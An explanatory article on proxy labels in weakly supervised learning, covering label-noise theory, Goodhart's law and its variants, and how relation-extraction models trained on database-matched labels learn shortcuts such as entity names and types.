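# Proxy labels in weakly supervised learning: how models learn the label instead of the intended concept

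## Proxy labels, label errors and Goodhart's law

Supervised learning is a form of machine learning in which a model learns to predict answers from examples that already have them. Each example pairs an input (an image, a sentence, a patient's record) with an answer, called a label, and training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels about as well as they can. If the label takes one of a few fixed values, such as "complaint" or "not a complaint", the model is called a classifier. Textbook descriptions treat the labels as true, but Zhou notes in *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* that true labels are hard to get for many tasks because labelling a large training set costs so much.

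People therefore train on the data they have. A hospital that wants to know which patients need care has records of their bills but not of their need. A *proxy label* is a label used in training in place of what the designers want the model to predict, which is called the *intended concept*. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples, including re-arrest as a proxy for recidivism, loan default for creditworthiness, and a supervisor's review for job performance. Nobody observes creditworthiness directly, so any label for it is an indirect measurement and can be wrong. Y denotes the intended concept and Ỹ ("Y tilde") the proxy label. *Clean labels* are labels that someone has checked directly against Y, usually by careful human annotation.

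*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, a 2023 paper, acknowledges that in a loose sense all supervised learning uses proxies, since recorded values never quite match the variable of interest. It prefers to reserve the word "proxy" for labels that are a different kind of thing from the target, such as medical costs used as a label for illness. This distinction is useful but hard to maintain. A weaker model's guess at the right answer is the same kind of thing as the right answer, but it causes much the same problem as medical costs do, because its errors have their own causes, which a model trained on those guesses can learn.

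*Weak supervision* is training on labels from cheap, imperfect sources such as rules, databases, records or other models. Many writers also use the term for semi-supervised learning, where a small part of the data has good labels and the rest has none. Zhou's survey covers both uses by distinguishing incomplete supervision (some examples lack labels), inexact supervision (a label describes a whole image and not the objects in it) and inaccurate supervision (some labels are wrong). Semi-supervised learning falls under incomplete supervision and proxy labels mostly under inaccurate supervision, but in practice the categories mix. For example, incomplete supervision becomes inaccurate supervision when a model fills in the missing labels and training continues on its guesses.

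### What a learner trained on proxy labels estimates

Let Y and Ỹ each be 0 or 1, and let x be the input. The designers want P(Y=1|x), the probability that the intended concept applies to an item with features x. Training on Ỹ never touches that quantity. Suppose that among the training items that look like x, a share q has the proxy label 1, and that the model outputs a probability f for all of them. Under the usual log loss, a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes, the average penalty on these items is

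−q log f − (1−q) log(1−f).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives f = q. With enough data, q approaches P(Ỹ=1|x), and so does the output of any model flexible enough to fit it. The calculation does not involve Y, so whether more data and a larger model also bring f closer to P(Y=1|x) depends entirely on how the two probabilities are related.

That relation is simple to write down. Call α(x) the chance that a true 1 gets the label 0, and β(x) the chance that a true 0 gets the label 1. A proxy label of 1 can arise from a true 1 that kept its value or from a true 0 that flipped, so

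P(Ỹ=1|x) = (1−α(x)) P(Y=1|x) + β(x) (1−P(Y=1|x)).

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) bases its whole analysis on this identity. Everything that follows about harmless and harmful errors comes from substituting different functions for α and β.

### Random label noise

*Random label noise* consists of label errors that do not depend on the input. In the plainest version every label flips with the same probability ρ, whatever the item and whatever its true class. Then α and β both equal ρ, and the identity becomes

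P(Ỹ=1|x) = ρ + (1−2ρ) P(Y=1|x).

A classifier makes the fewest mistakes when it answers "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" exceeds one half. If every label has the same chance ρ of being flipped, a true probability P(Y=1|x) becomes a proxy probability of ρ + (1−2ρ)P(Y=1|x). A true probability of one half stays at one half, and as long as ρ is below one half, the factor (1−2ρ) is positive, so a larger true probability always means a larger proxy probability. Every item therefore stays on the same side of one half, and the best decision is the same as with clean labels. With one label in five flipped, for example, a true probability of 90% becomes 74% and one of 40% becomes 44%.

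This result is well established. Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021) give the same formula in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) restates a version for any number of classes, in which the best classifier for the noisy labels is also best for the clean ones, given unlimited data and a symmetric loss function. The result is one reason practitioners often accept cheap labels.

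The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a flexible model. Real datasets are finite, and noise makes each label less informative. Menon and colleagues prove that when a fraction ρ of the labels flip, a classifier's excess error on the true labels (its error above the best achievable) is at most 1/(1−2ρ) times its excess error on the noisy labels. That factor is about 1.7 when 20% of the labels flip and 10 when 45% do. Long and Servedio showed in 2008 that models restricted to a straight-line boundary and trained with a common family of losses can perform close to random guessing, even under uniform noise.

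The cut-off also matters. Suppose a clinic wants to recall everyone with at least a 10% chance of a disease, and a fifth of its training labels are flipped at random. The formula never gives a proxy probability below 20%, so a model that has learned the proxy perfectly would recall every patient. To recall only the intended patients, the clinic would have to raise the cut-off to 26%, and it can calculate that figure only if it knows ρ.

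The two classes can also have different error rates. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) still counts noise as independent of the input when the flip rate depends only on the true class, so this noise is random in the sense used here, but it shifts the decision boundary. If a proxy misses 40% of true positives and never adds a false one, the proxy probability is 0.6 times the true probability, and it exceeds one half only when the true probability exceeds 83%. A classifier trained on such labels predicts the positive class far too rarely. It still ranks items in the right order, so lowering the cut-off to 30% corrects the decisions, though this again requires knowing the error rates.

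### Systematic label error

Label errors are *systematic* when they can be predicted from features of the input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one.

Label errors whose rate varies with the input need not change the best decision. Menon and colleagues show that if labels in both classes flip at the same rate ρ(x), and ρ(x) is below one half at every input, the best yes-or-no answer at a cut-off of one half stays the same. For example, readers could mislabel 30% of blurry X-rays and 2% of sharp ones without changing the best answer for any X-ray, as long as positives and negatives are mislabelled at the same rate within each group.

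The damage begins when the labels for a recognisable group of items are wrong more often than right. Suppose the probability of a wrong label, ρ(x), is 0.9 for such a group. An item with a 90% chance of being a true positive then has a proxy probability of 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 18%. The model that best fits the proxy will confidently predict "no", and more labels from the same source will only make it more confident. This is why the 2026 paper on label noise requires the label to be informative about the truth at each input, not just to agree with it on average. The overall agreement rate, which is the figure people usually have, does not show whether a label meets this requirement.

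Similar results hold when the label is a number instead of a class. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows for linear regression that if the error in a proxy outcome is uncorrelated with the inputs and the true outcome, fitting the proxy recovers the true coefficients on average. Correlated error biases the estimates. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) says that researchers often assume the error is uncorrelated, but cites research suggesting the opposite in a variety of settings, including the relation between arrests and offences.

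A *shortcut feature* predicts the proxy label but is not part of the intended concept. Systematic label errors create shortcut features because any feature that predicts the errors helps predict the label.

### A thousand messages

The effect of label errors depends heavily on their pattern. In a hypothetical example, a firm wants to detect complaints in customer messages. It has 1,000 messages, of which 500 are complaints, and a proxy label that is correct for 800 of the 1,000.

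Suppose first that the 200 errors are random. A classifier that judges the content of every message correctly scores 80% against the proxy, because the proxy is wrong on the other 20%. No general rule does better, since no feature of a message predicts whether its label is wrong. A large enough model could memorise the 200 wrong labels and reach 100% on the training set, but that would not help it with new messages.

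Now suppose the proxy is "the message came through the returns form", and the form puts an order number at the top of every message. Suppose also that 400 of the 500 complaints and 100 of the other 500 messages came through the form. The proxy still agrees with the truth on 80% of messages, but the order number is a shortcut feature that predicts the proxy label perfectly. A classifier that uses only the order number scores 100% against the proxy and 80% against the truth.

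| | Proxy score, random errors | Proxy score, label follows order number | True score | True score where order number and complaints are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the content | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier that looks for the order number | 68% | 100% | 80% | 50% |

With random errors, training favours the classifier that reads the content, which agrees with 80% of the labels, against 68% for the one that reads the order number. The 68% comes from 640 messages on which the order number is a good guide and the label did not flip, plus 40 on which both are wrong and so agree. When the label follows the order number, training favours the classifier that reads the order number, by 100% to 80%. The firm's measured score would then be twenty points higher, but its classifier would be twenty points less accurate on the intended concept.

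The last column shows what happens when the setting changes. If the firm adds an order number to every message, whichever form it came through, the classifier calls all of them complaints and is right on half. Its accuracy is 50% whenever the order number is equally common in complaints and other messages, because the two classes are the same size and each extra complaint it identifies is offset by another message it wrongly calls a complaint. The firm would not have seen the problem in its own test results, because a test set labelled by the same proxy repeats the same errors. Proxy labels alone cannot in general reveal the problem, and *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves this for most classification problems of this sort.

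### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is best known in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart had observed in 1975 that monetary indicators broke down after central banks adopted them as targets. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the idea from his observation to machine learning, where training consists of optimizing a metric.

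Goodhart's law covers many cases. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, narrow it to those where optimisation makes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy collapse, and they distinguish four ways this can happen.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest form and the only unavoidable one. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise that raises it. Suppose a team labels essays with a single annotator's mark and takes the top 1% as its examples of excellent writing. Some of those essays will be there because the annotator was generous. If true quality and annotator error are normally distributed with equal variance, an essay marked four points above the mean is, on average, only two points above the mean in true quality. Essays with higher marks are still better on average, so selecting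 by mark works, but less well than the marks suggest.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relation between label and concept no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can withstand. The same can happen when length is the label for thoroughness in written answers. Between 50 and 300 words, length may be a fair guide, since longer answers tend to cover more. But a search for the highest-scoring answers will find 5,000-word texts that repeat themselves, which were rare in the data in which length looked like a sensible label.

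In *causal* Goodhart, the person in charge changes the system in a way that breaks the link between the label and the intended concept. Suppose a help desk uses "ticket closed" as its label for "problem solved". For years the label is accurate because staff close tickets after solving problems. Then a manager has the software close every ticket after three days. More tickets are now labeled as solved, although customers are no better off, and a model trained on the new records learns which tickets are three days old.

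*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. If a shop treats reviews from verified buyers as honest, sellers have a reason to refund friends who buy the product and praise it, and the label becomes less informative once they do.

The message classifier is not an obvious instance of any of these. Nobody manipulated the labels, and the firm did nothing to the order numbers until later. It does fit a less well-known part of Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, on "ignored additional causes", where the goal is only one of several things that affect the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant say the result is either a worse form of the regressional effect or an extremal effect, depending on how the additional cause behaves. Here, the additional cause is a form that customers use for mixed reasons. When the labels are fixed, the causal and adversarial variants matter mainly for how the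 labels were produced and for what people do once the model is in use.

### Whether the name fits

A fair objection is that Goodhart's law does not apply here. The law describes a good measure that goes bad, but the firm's label was wrong on the same 200 messages before and after training. That looks like plain misspecification, in which the firm chose the wrong target and the model learned it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the blog post in which Garrabrant first set out the four variants, raises this objection to the regressional one. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, so choosing tall players will not find the best player, but choosing them does not make height a worse guide. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) also supports the narrow reading. It describes the law as applying to a score that is valid for an initial group of systems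 but becomes less valid as developers build new systems to raise it. Fixed training labels do not lose validity in this way.

Not every imperfect proxy produces the more dramatic effect, in which optimising does harm. *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay that tries to build the simplest model of this effect, finds that a proxy equal to the goal plus noise of roughly constant size is not enough, because the highest proxy values still tend to go with high values of the goal. The effect requires a trade-off, as in an example from one of the essay's readers. Let the goal be x + y and the proxy be x, with x² + y² ≤ 2. If x starts at 0 and y at 1, raising x helps until both equal 1 and the goal is 2. After that, x can rise only if y falls, and when x reaches its maximum of about 1.41, y is 0 and the goal has dropped to about 1.41.

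The firm's 200 disputed messages create a trade-off of this kind, because no classifier can match both the label and the truth on them. A classifier that already gets every other message right can match another proxy label only by misclassifying that message.

This suggests a reply to the objection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Goodhart's law as a "misspecification-amplifying effect": optimisation enlarges small differences between what people say they want and what they do want. On that view, the two diagnoses are compatible, because misspecification is the gap between Ỹ and Y, which exists before training starts, and Goodhart's law concerns how performance on Y changes as the model fits Ỹ more closely. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless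 for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. If true performance levels off, the wrong label explains nearly all of the problem. If true performance rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing, the fitting itself has done damage, and the point at which training stops matters.

I find this the better way to put the question, but it does not answer it, even for the firm.

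The result in that case depends on what the classifier would otherwise have learned. Suppose it first learns to use angry wording, which identifies 90% of messages correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the order number. It then scores 74% on the proxy. If further training teaches it to use the order number instead, its proxy score rises to 100% while its true score falls from 90% to 80%. But if wording alone could identify at most 70% of messages correctly, switching to the order number would raise the true score by ten points, and the firm would benefit from using the faulty label.

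Stronger fitting can mean training longer, using a bigger model, adding more proxy-labelled data, or choosing among many models by their proxy score, and these may have different effects. *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* notes that adding weakly labelled data sometimes lowers performance, whereas adding ordinary labelled data typically raises it. The only way to tell whether a given proxy label has this effect is to measure performance against clean labels in each case.

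## Database matches as labels for relations in text

Relation extraction is the task of finding statements in text about how two things are related. An extractor given a news report that Roger McNamee founded the investment firm Elevation Partners should return both names and the relation "founded". Researchers call the people, organisations and places that the names refer to *entities*, and they call a pair of entities with a relation between them a *fact*. Search engines and question-answering systems use databases of such facts.

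Training an extractor on clean labels requires people to read sentences and mark the relations in them. One standard hand-labelled collection of the 2000s held fewer than 17,000 marked relations, while Freebase, a free online database of general knowledge, held 116 million facts in 2008. In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) used Freebase instead of annotators. Their method, *distant supervision*, labels text automatically by matching it to facts in a database.

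### How a database labels a sentence

A program tags the people, organisations and places in each sentence. If a sentence contains two tagged entities and Freebase lists a relation between them, the sentence becomes a training example for that relation. Suppose Freebase lists Richmond as a place in Virginia and Nantes as a place in France. A sentence that calls Richmond the capital of Virginia then becomes an example of one place containing another. So does a sentence about how Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France, although a reader couldn't learn from it where Nantes is.

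The method then extracts features from each sentence. These are the words between the two names, the parts of speech, a word or two on either side, the grammatical path that joins the names, and the type of each entity (person, place and so on). Mintz and colleagues pooled the features from every sentence that mentions the same pair, because one sentence often leaves the relation ambiguous. "Steven Spielberg's film" could refer to a film he directed, wrote or produced, and a second sentence may show which. A classifier learns a weight for each feature and returns a relation for each pair, with a confidence score. For negative examples, the researchers sampled pairs that Freebase does not list as related.

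The classifier was trained on 800,000 Wikipedia articles and run on 400,000 others. It extracted 10,000 facts across 102 relations, and 67.6% of them were correct. Patterns learned by earlier systems that retrained on their own output tended to drift from the intended meaning, a problem this approach avoided.

Here the intended concept Y is 1 when a sentence states the relation between two entities, and the proxy label Ỹ is 1 when Freebase lists that relation for them. The label is a false positive when the sentence mentions a pair that Freebase lists but doesn't state their relation, and a false negative when the sentence states a relation that Freebase lacks. False positives depend on why writers mention two entities together, and false negatives depend on which entities Freebase covers well, so neither kind of error is random.

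### At least one sentence per pair

Wikipedia suits this method better than news does, because its articles exist to state facts about their subjects and much of Freebase came from Wikipedia. Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, checked whether matched sentences stated the relation, using 100 sentences from the *New York Times* and 100 from Wikipedia for each of three relations. For nationality, 38% of the news sentences did not state the relation, compared with 20% of the Wikipedia sentences. The figures were 35% and 20% for place of birth, and 20% and 10% for one place containing another. Newspapers often mention people together with their country because they report what happens there, and they seldom need to add that someone is a citizen.

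An extractor can learn these errors. Company founders are often also directors, so many news sentences that name a founder and their company describe the founder as a director. Distant supervision labels these sentences "founded", and the phrase "director of" gains a high weight. The phrase is a shortcut feature, because many directors did not found the company. Riedel and colleagues checked the 100 facts that a distantly supervised extractor labelled "founded" with the highest confidence, and only 45 were right. Most of the errors came from phrases of this kind.

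To address this, they assumed only that at least one of the sentences mentioning a related pair states the relation, not that all of them do. The model has one variable for each pair, which holds the relation, and a yes-or-no variable for each sentence, which records whether the sentence states it. The sentence variables are unlabeled, so the model has to infer them during training. If Freebase lists a relation for the pair, a proposed set of values gains a point when at least one sentence is marked yes and loses a point when none is. If Freebase lists no relation, the set loses a point for every sentence marked yes. The model can therefore mark the sentence about a managing director no if another sentence reports the founding.

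With this change, 72 of the top 100 "founded" facts were right. Over the 1,000 facts of all kinds in which the model was most confident, precision rose from 87% to 91%. But many pairs appear together in only one sentence, and for these the weaker assumption is the same as the original one. If the only sentence about a founder and a company describes the founder as a director, the model must still treat it as stating that the person founded the company.

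### Checking the labels by hand

The matched *New York Times* text became NYT10, the most popular dataset for distant supervision for a decade. Researchers trained on one part of it and tested on another, and the labels in both parts came from database matches. Some also checked their system's most confident predictions by hand, but most later studies omitted this check.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Manual Evaluation Matters*, re-annotated 9,744 sentences from the test set. These were every sentence the database had labelled with a relation, plus 5,000 it had labelled "no relation" but that a trained model scored as most likely to contain one. Four annotators read each sentence without seeing the database label. The database labels were wrong for about 53% of the entity pairs. Counted by facts, the labels had a precision of 69.1%, so nearly a third of the labelled facts had no support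 in the text, and a recall of 33.9%, so they missed about two thirds of the facts the annotators found.

The 53% is not an estimate for NYT10 as a whole, because the 5,000 added sentences were chosen as likely to contain missed relations, and most of the sentences left out state no relation. The precision figure does not have this problem, because the annotators read every sentence with a positive label.

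The labels' error rate depends heavily on the relation. In *Towards Accurate and Consistent Evaluation* (2020), Zhu, Wang and colleagues had annotators judge 9,955 positively labeled sentences from NYT10, and 5,202 of them (52%) stated the relation. The table shows five of the 21 relations.

| Relation given by the database | Labelled sentences | Sentences that state it | Pairs with at least one such sentence |
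|---|---|---|---|
| Person works for company | 591 | 468 (79%) | 230 of 278 |
| Nationality | 1,128 | 731 (65%) | 320 of 523 |
| Place lived | 861 | 225 (26%) | 96 of 439 |
| Place of birth | 383 | 34 (9%) | 34 of 256 |
| Capital of country | 570 | 45 (8%) | 17 of 48 |

In the last column, the weaker assumption fails for 222 of the 256 place-of-birth pairs, so for those pairs no method of choosing the best sentence could have found a correct one. Over all 21 relations, it holds for about 61% of the pairs. Riedel and colleagues had found a much lower failure rate for place of birth, 35% of sentences against 91% here, although their figure for nationality is close to the one here. The gap for place of birth is too wide to be due to chance. The annotators may have applied a stricter standard to birthplaces, or the samples may have contained different kinds of sentence.

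### Rankings that change with the labels

If the errors were random, wrong labels in a test set would lower every system's score but leave the better systems ahead. Gao and colleagues tested this by scoring the same systems on both kinds of label. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC). An extractor ranks its facts by confidence, and including more of the list raises recall but usually lowers precision. The AUC combines both into one number, which is 100 for a perfect system.

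| System | AUC on database labels | AUC on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| RESIDE | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| RL-DSRE | 32.6 | 55.1 |
| PCNN with attention | 32.2 | 56.8 |
| BGWA | 31.0 | 47.8 |

The two columns come from test sets of different sizes, so only comparisons within a column mean much. PCNN with attention is a neural network that processes all the sentences about a pair and gives more weight to those that seem to state the relation, an approach similar to the at-least-one assumption. RESIDE beats it by about one point on database labels but loses to it by 21 points on human labels. RESIDE has the best published score of the four models, yet it performs worst on human labels.

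Gao and colleagues suspect that RESIDE and BGWA come last on human labels because both receive the type of each entity as an extra input. Types predict the database label well even when the sentence states no relation, since a person and a city are more likely to have a birthplace link than two companies are. This explanation fits the ranking, but the paper does not report results for RESIDE without types, which would have tested it directly.

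A smaller result in the same paper also suggests that systems were using such cues. The original NYT10 had separate relations for the capitals of US states, Mexican states, Japanese prefectures and so on. Gao and colleagues merged twelve of these into one relation for regional capitals, and also merged or removed a few others. The AUC of PCNN with attention then fell from 33.6 to 32.2 on database labels, even though fewer classes should make a task easier. They guess that a model could raise its score under the old scheme by predicting "capital of a US state" whenever the first entity was a US state, whatever the sentence said.

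Partial checks by hand can miss all of this. Zhu and colleagues found that 94% of the 50 most confident predictions from PCNN with attention were right. But those 50 covered only five of the 21 relations, and averaged over all the relations, the system's F1 score was below 30%. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only when both are.)

### True facts that the text does not state

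A sentence in the *New York Times* data mentions that the Austrian writer Arthur Schnitzler wrote a story set in Vienna. Gao and colleagues took BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large body of general text, and trained it further on NYT10. Given the sentence about Schnitzler, the model predicted the relation "place of birth". Schnitzler was born in Vienna and Freebase contains that fact, so the prediction counts as correct under the database label, even though the sentence does not establish where he was born.

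Gao and colleagues found that most of BERT's errors on human labels were like this one. They suggest this is probably because BERT had already stored many facts during its earlier training and because it learns associations between particular names and relations more readily than older networks do. Both help a model predict database labels, because the label for a sentence about Schnitzler and Vienna depends only on whether the two are related in the world. A model that has stored that relation can predict the label without using the rest of the sentence.

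Sentences that mention a person together with their birthplace meet the condition described in the previous section, in which labels for a recognisable group of items are wrong more often than right. The database labels all of these sentences "place of birth", and Zhu and colleagues counted about nine in ten of those labels as wrong. A network that sees only words and grammar has trouble recognising the group because it cannot tell a birthplace from any other city in the news. A model that knows where people were born can recognise it easily, so knowledge that would help with almost any other task makes this proxy easier to exploit.

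This matters even when the extracted fact is true, because an extractor is meant to find facts that are not yet in the database, and those often concern people about whom a language model has learned little. If the extractor has learned that a writer's name near a city's name is enough for "place of birth", it will give wrong birthplaces for obscure writers with the same confidence as correct ones. Someone tracing a fact to its source would also find a sentence that does not support it.

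BERT's closer fit to the database labels made it worse at the intended task only among its most confident predictions. Over the whole list of predictions, BERT's best version reached an AUC of about 60 on human labels, ahead of 56.8 for PCNN with attention. But when Gao and colleagues compared the two systems on the same sentences, BERT's most confident predictions were clearly better than PCNN's on database labels and clearly worse on human labels. Someone adding facts to a database would accept these predictions first.

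The obvious fix is to hide the names. Gao and colleagues trained a version of BERT with both entities masked during and after training, so it had to rely on the rest of the sentence. Its most confident predictions were more precise than those of ordinary BERT. It fell behind on less confident predictions, because names also carry legitimate information and without them it found fewer facts. Training on all the sentences about a pair of entities at once had helped older networks but did not help BERT, and the attention method lowered BERT's AUC on human labels to 51.2.

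### Names against context

In *Learning from Context or Names?*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) measured how much a model relies on names by training BERT several times on the same examples, removing a different part of the input each time. They used TACRED, a dataset of about 106,000 human-labelled examples from news and web text.

| What the model receives | F1 on TACRED |
|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0.683 |
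| The sentence, with entity types in place of names | 0.686 |
| The sentence, with both names blanked out | 0.570 |
| The two names and nothing else | 0.466 |
| The two entity types and nothing else | 0.277 |

Nobody can tell from two names alone what a sentence states about them, so the score of 0.466 measures how well a model can guess on this dataset. On Wiki80, a dataset built from Wikipedia, names alone gave 78% accuracy, compared with 91% for whole sentences.

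The second row suggests that a model mostly needs a name's type, since replacing names with types did not reduce performance overall. The specific name can even mislead the model. In TACRED's training examples, "Washington" appeared only with the relation for the state where someone lives. Given a sentence stating that a woman was born in Washington state, the model predicted that she lived there.

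The drop from 0.683 to 0.570 overstates the model's dependence on shortcuts. Peng and colleagues sampled the errors that BERT made only when the names were blank. In 42% of them, the sentence stated the relation clearly and the model still missed it, which suggests that it had been using the names to get such cases right. In another 31%, even a person could not have identified the relation without the names, and the remaining 27% had become ambiguous, for instance between a country and a state. So more than half of these errors came from removing information that a careful reader would use.

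Peng and colleagues' own remedy adds a stage before the main training, in which they hide each name with a probability of 70%. The model sees pairs of sentences and learns to give similar internal representations to those that express the same relation. The labels for this stage come from distant supervision, so two sentences count as alike if Wikidata, a later database like Freebase, lists the same relation for their entities. Peng and colleagues accept the wrong labels because this stage only has to give the model a better starting point. It raised F1 from 0.211 to 0.485 with 1% of TACRED's training data, but only from 0.683 to 0.695 with all of it.

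### Correct labels on a selected sample

People labelled TACRED, so database matches cannot explain what models learned from it. Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, trace the models' shallow heuristics to the choice of entity pairs shown to annotators.

Suppose a sentence reports that Ed was born in 1561 to John and Mary. An annotator who labelled every pair of a person and a year would label Ed and 1561 as "date of birth", and would label both John and 1561 and Mary and 1561 as "no relation". TACRED's annotators labelled only 17.2% of the pairs whose types fit one of the relations, and the selection favoured pairs that were likely to be related. If a sentence reported a birth, the dataset usually included the person who was born and left out the parents. Most "no relation" examples came from sentences that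 did not state the relation for anyone.

A model can do well on such data without identifying who was born. Rosenman and colleagues describe two rules it could use. The *event heuristic* checks whether the sentence states the relation at all, for any pair. The *type heuristic* checks whether the two entities are of the right types, such as a person and a date. A model that combines these rules gives the answer "date of birth" for Ed, for John and for Mary. Types alone can strongly influence a model's answers. When the researchers ran a model trained on TACRED over 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that contained a person and a religion, it assigned the person to the religion in 38% of them. In a sample of 100 such answers, 42 were wrong.

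TACRED's test examples have the same gaps as its training examples, so they could not expose the combined rule. The researchers therefore built a *challenge set*, which consists of examples chosen so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. They ran a TACRED-trained version of SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, over a large number of Wikipedia sentences. They kept the sentences in which it assigned the same relation to two different pairs, because at least one of the two answers was probably wrong. From these they drew 100 sentences for each of 30 relations and judged every relevant pair by hand, which gave 10,844 examples.

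SpanBERT was right on 89.7% of the pairs that had the relation and 42.5% of those that did not. The second figure somewhat understates its accuracy, because the researchers had selected sentences on which it probably made a mistake. Three other models, whose errors did not affect the selection, were right on 63% to 65% of the pairs without the relation and 70% to 84% of the pairs with it. The weakness is therefore general, though milder than SpanBERT's result suggests.

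The researchers reduced this problem by changing the task. They trained SpanBERT to answer questions about passages of text, then asked it questions such as who founded a given company. If the model named the right entity, they counted the relation as present. This version was right on 78.7% of the unrelated pairs. To answer a question about who did something, a model has to connect the event to a particular person, which TACRED's examples rarely required. However, accuracy on related pairs fell to 71.5%, and F1 on TACRED's own test fell from 70.8% to 59.1%.

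The more direct repair was to supply the missing examples. Rosenman and colleagues added half of the challenge set to the training data, enlarging it by 8%, and tested on the other half. SpanBERT's accuracy on unrelated pairs rose from 41.6% to 83.4%, while its accuracy on related pairs fell from 89.5% to 85.7%. Because both halves were selected the same way, the gain on other difficult sentences may be smaller. F1 on TACRED's own test only moved from 70.8% to 71.0%, so a team that measured only this score would have missed both the fault and the repair.

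They advise labeling every relevant pair in a sentence when building new datasets. If this costs too much, annotators who label one pair should at least label every other pair that has the same entity types. Shortcut features can also arise without the systematic label errors described in the previous section. In TACRED, a shortcut can arise from correct labels if the selected examples leave out the cases where it fails.

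### Newer benchmarks and large language models

Later tests check whether models rely on names by changing the names. In *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, He, Chu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, DREB, by replacing the entities in test sentences with others of the same type from Wikidata. Each sentence still states the same relation, so a model that uses the rest of the sentence should give the same answer. They generated several candidates for each sentence. They used a model trained on names alone to help choose replacements that gave little hint of the relation, and a language model to help discard unnatural sentences.

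The F1 score of LUKE, a model whose earlier training covered entities as well as words, fell from 70.8 to 44.4 on TACRED. On Re-TACRED, a version with new labels and revised relations, it fell from 88.9 to 39.4. The cleaner labels raised the ordinary score by 18 points but did not reduce the model's dependence on names.

However, the size of the fall depends on how one chooses the new names. In *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) also replaced TACRED's entities with others of the same type, but they did not select names that reveal little about the relation. The score of their version of LUKE fell only from 71.1 to 63.8. DREB is better treated as a hard test than as an estimate of how often a model will fail on ordinary new names.

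Both papers also propose fixes. He and colleagues train the model on each sentence twice, once with its own entities and once with others of the same type, and penalise it when its two predictions differ. They also give less weight to examples that can be solved from the names alone. LUKE's score on the altered sentences rose to 62.4 for TACRED and 77.7 for Re-TACRED, while its score on each original test fell by about one point. Almost the whole gain disappeared when they removed the entity replacement. Some of the gain is unsurprising, because the training closely resembles the test on altered sentences.

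Mensah and colleagues reduce the information in a name without removing it. They blend the model's numerical representation of each entity with a random draw, and training limits how much detail about the particular entity the draw can carry. The results for LUKE on TACRED also show what full masking costs:

| Treatment of names | F1, original entities | F1, replaced entities |
|---|---|---|
| Names left as they are | 71.1 | 63.8 |
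| Names masked | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Names blended with noise | 70.4 | 66.5 |

Masking lowered the score even on the replaced entities, where the old names could no longer help. Mensah and colleagues note that their method does not extend easily to large language models.

Making such models larger does not solve the problem. Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?*, trained models on one dataset and tested them on others, using only relations about people's lives, such as birthplace and children. They used three datasets: a version of NYT10, a corrected version of TACRED called TACRED-RE, and Biographical, which other researchers had built largely automatically from Wikipedia. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the relations, for LLaMA 3.1 8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024 and that is small by current standards.

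| Preparation of LLaMA 3.1 8B | NYT10 | TACRED-RE | Biographical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Five examples from NYT10 in the prompt | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Trained on NYT10 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Trained on TACRED-RE | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Training on the database labels raised the score on NYT10 from 0.31 to 0.87 but lowered it on the human-labelled data from 0.58 to 0.45. On TACRED-RE, the model did better without this training. On Biographical, the training helped a little, but five examples in the prompt helped more. DeBERTa, which has about one twenty-fifth as many parameters as LLaMA, scored 0.48 on Biographical after the same training, compared with LLaMA's 0.30, though LLaMA did better on TACRED-RE. Arzt and colleagues suggest that the larger model fitted the errors in NYT10 more closely. They trained each model only once, so differences between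 single scores may partly reflect chance.

BERT had predicted relations that the text did not state, whereas LLaMA trained on NYT10 too often answered "none" on the other two datasets. Arzt and colleagues attribute LLaMA's errors mainly to contradictory labels. For example, an NYT10 sentence about Henryk Tomaszewski's death at his home in Warsaw has the database label "place of birth". If sentences about a death are sometimes labeled with a birth relation, training does little to teach a model to connect a sentence's wording with the relation it states.

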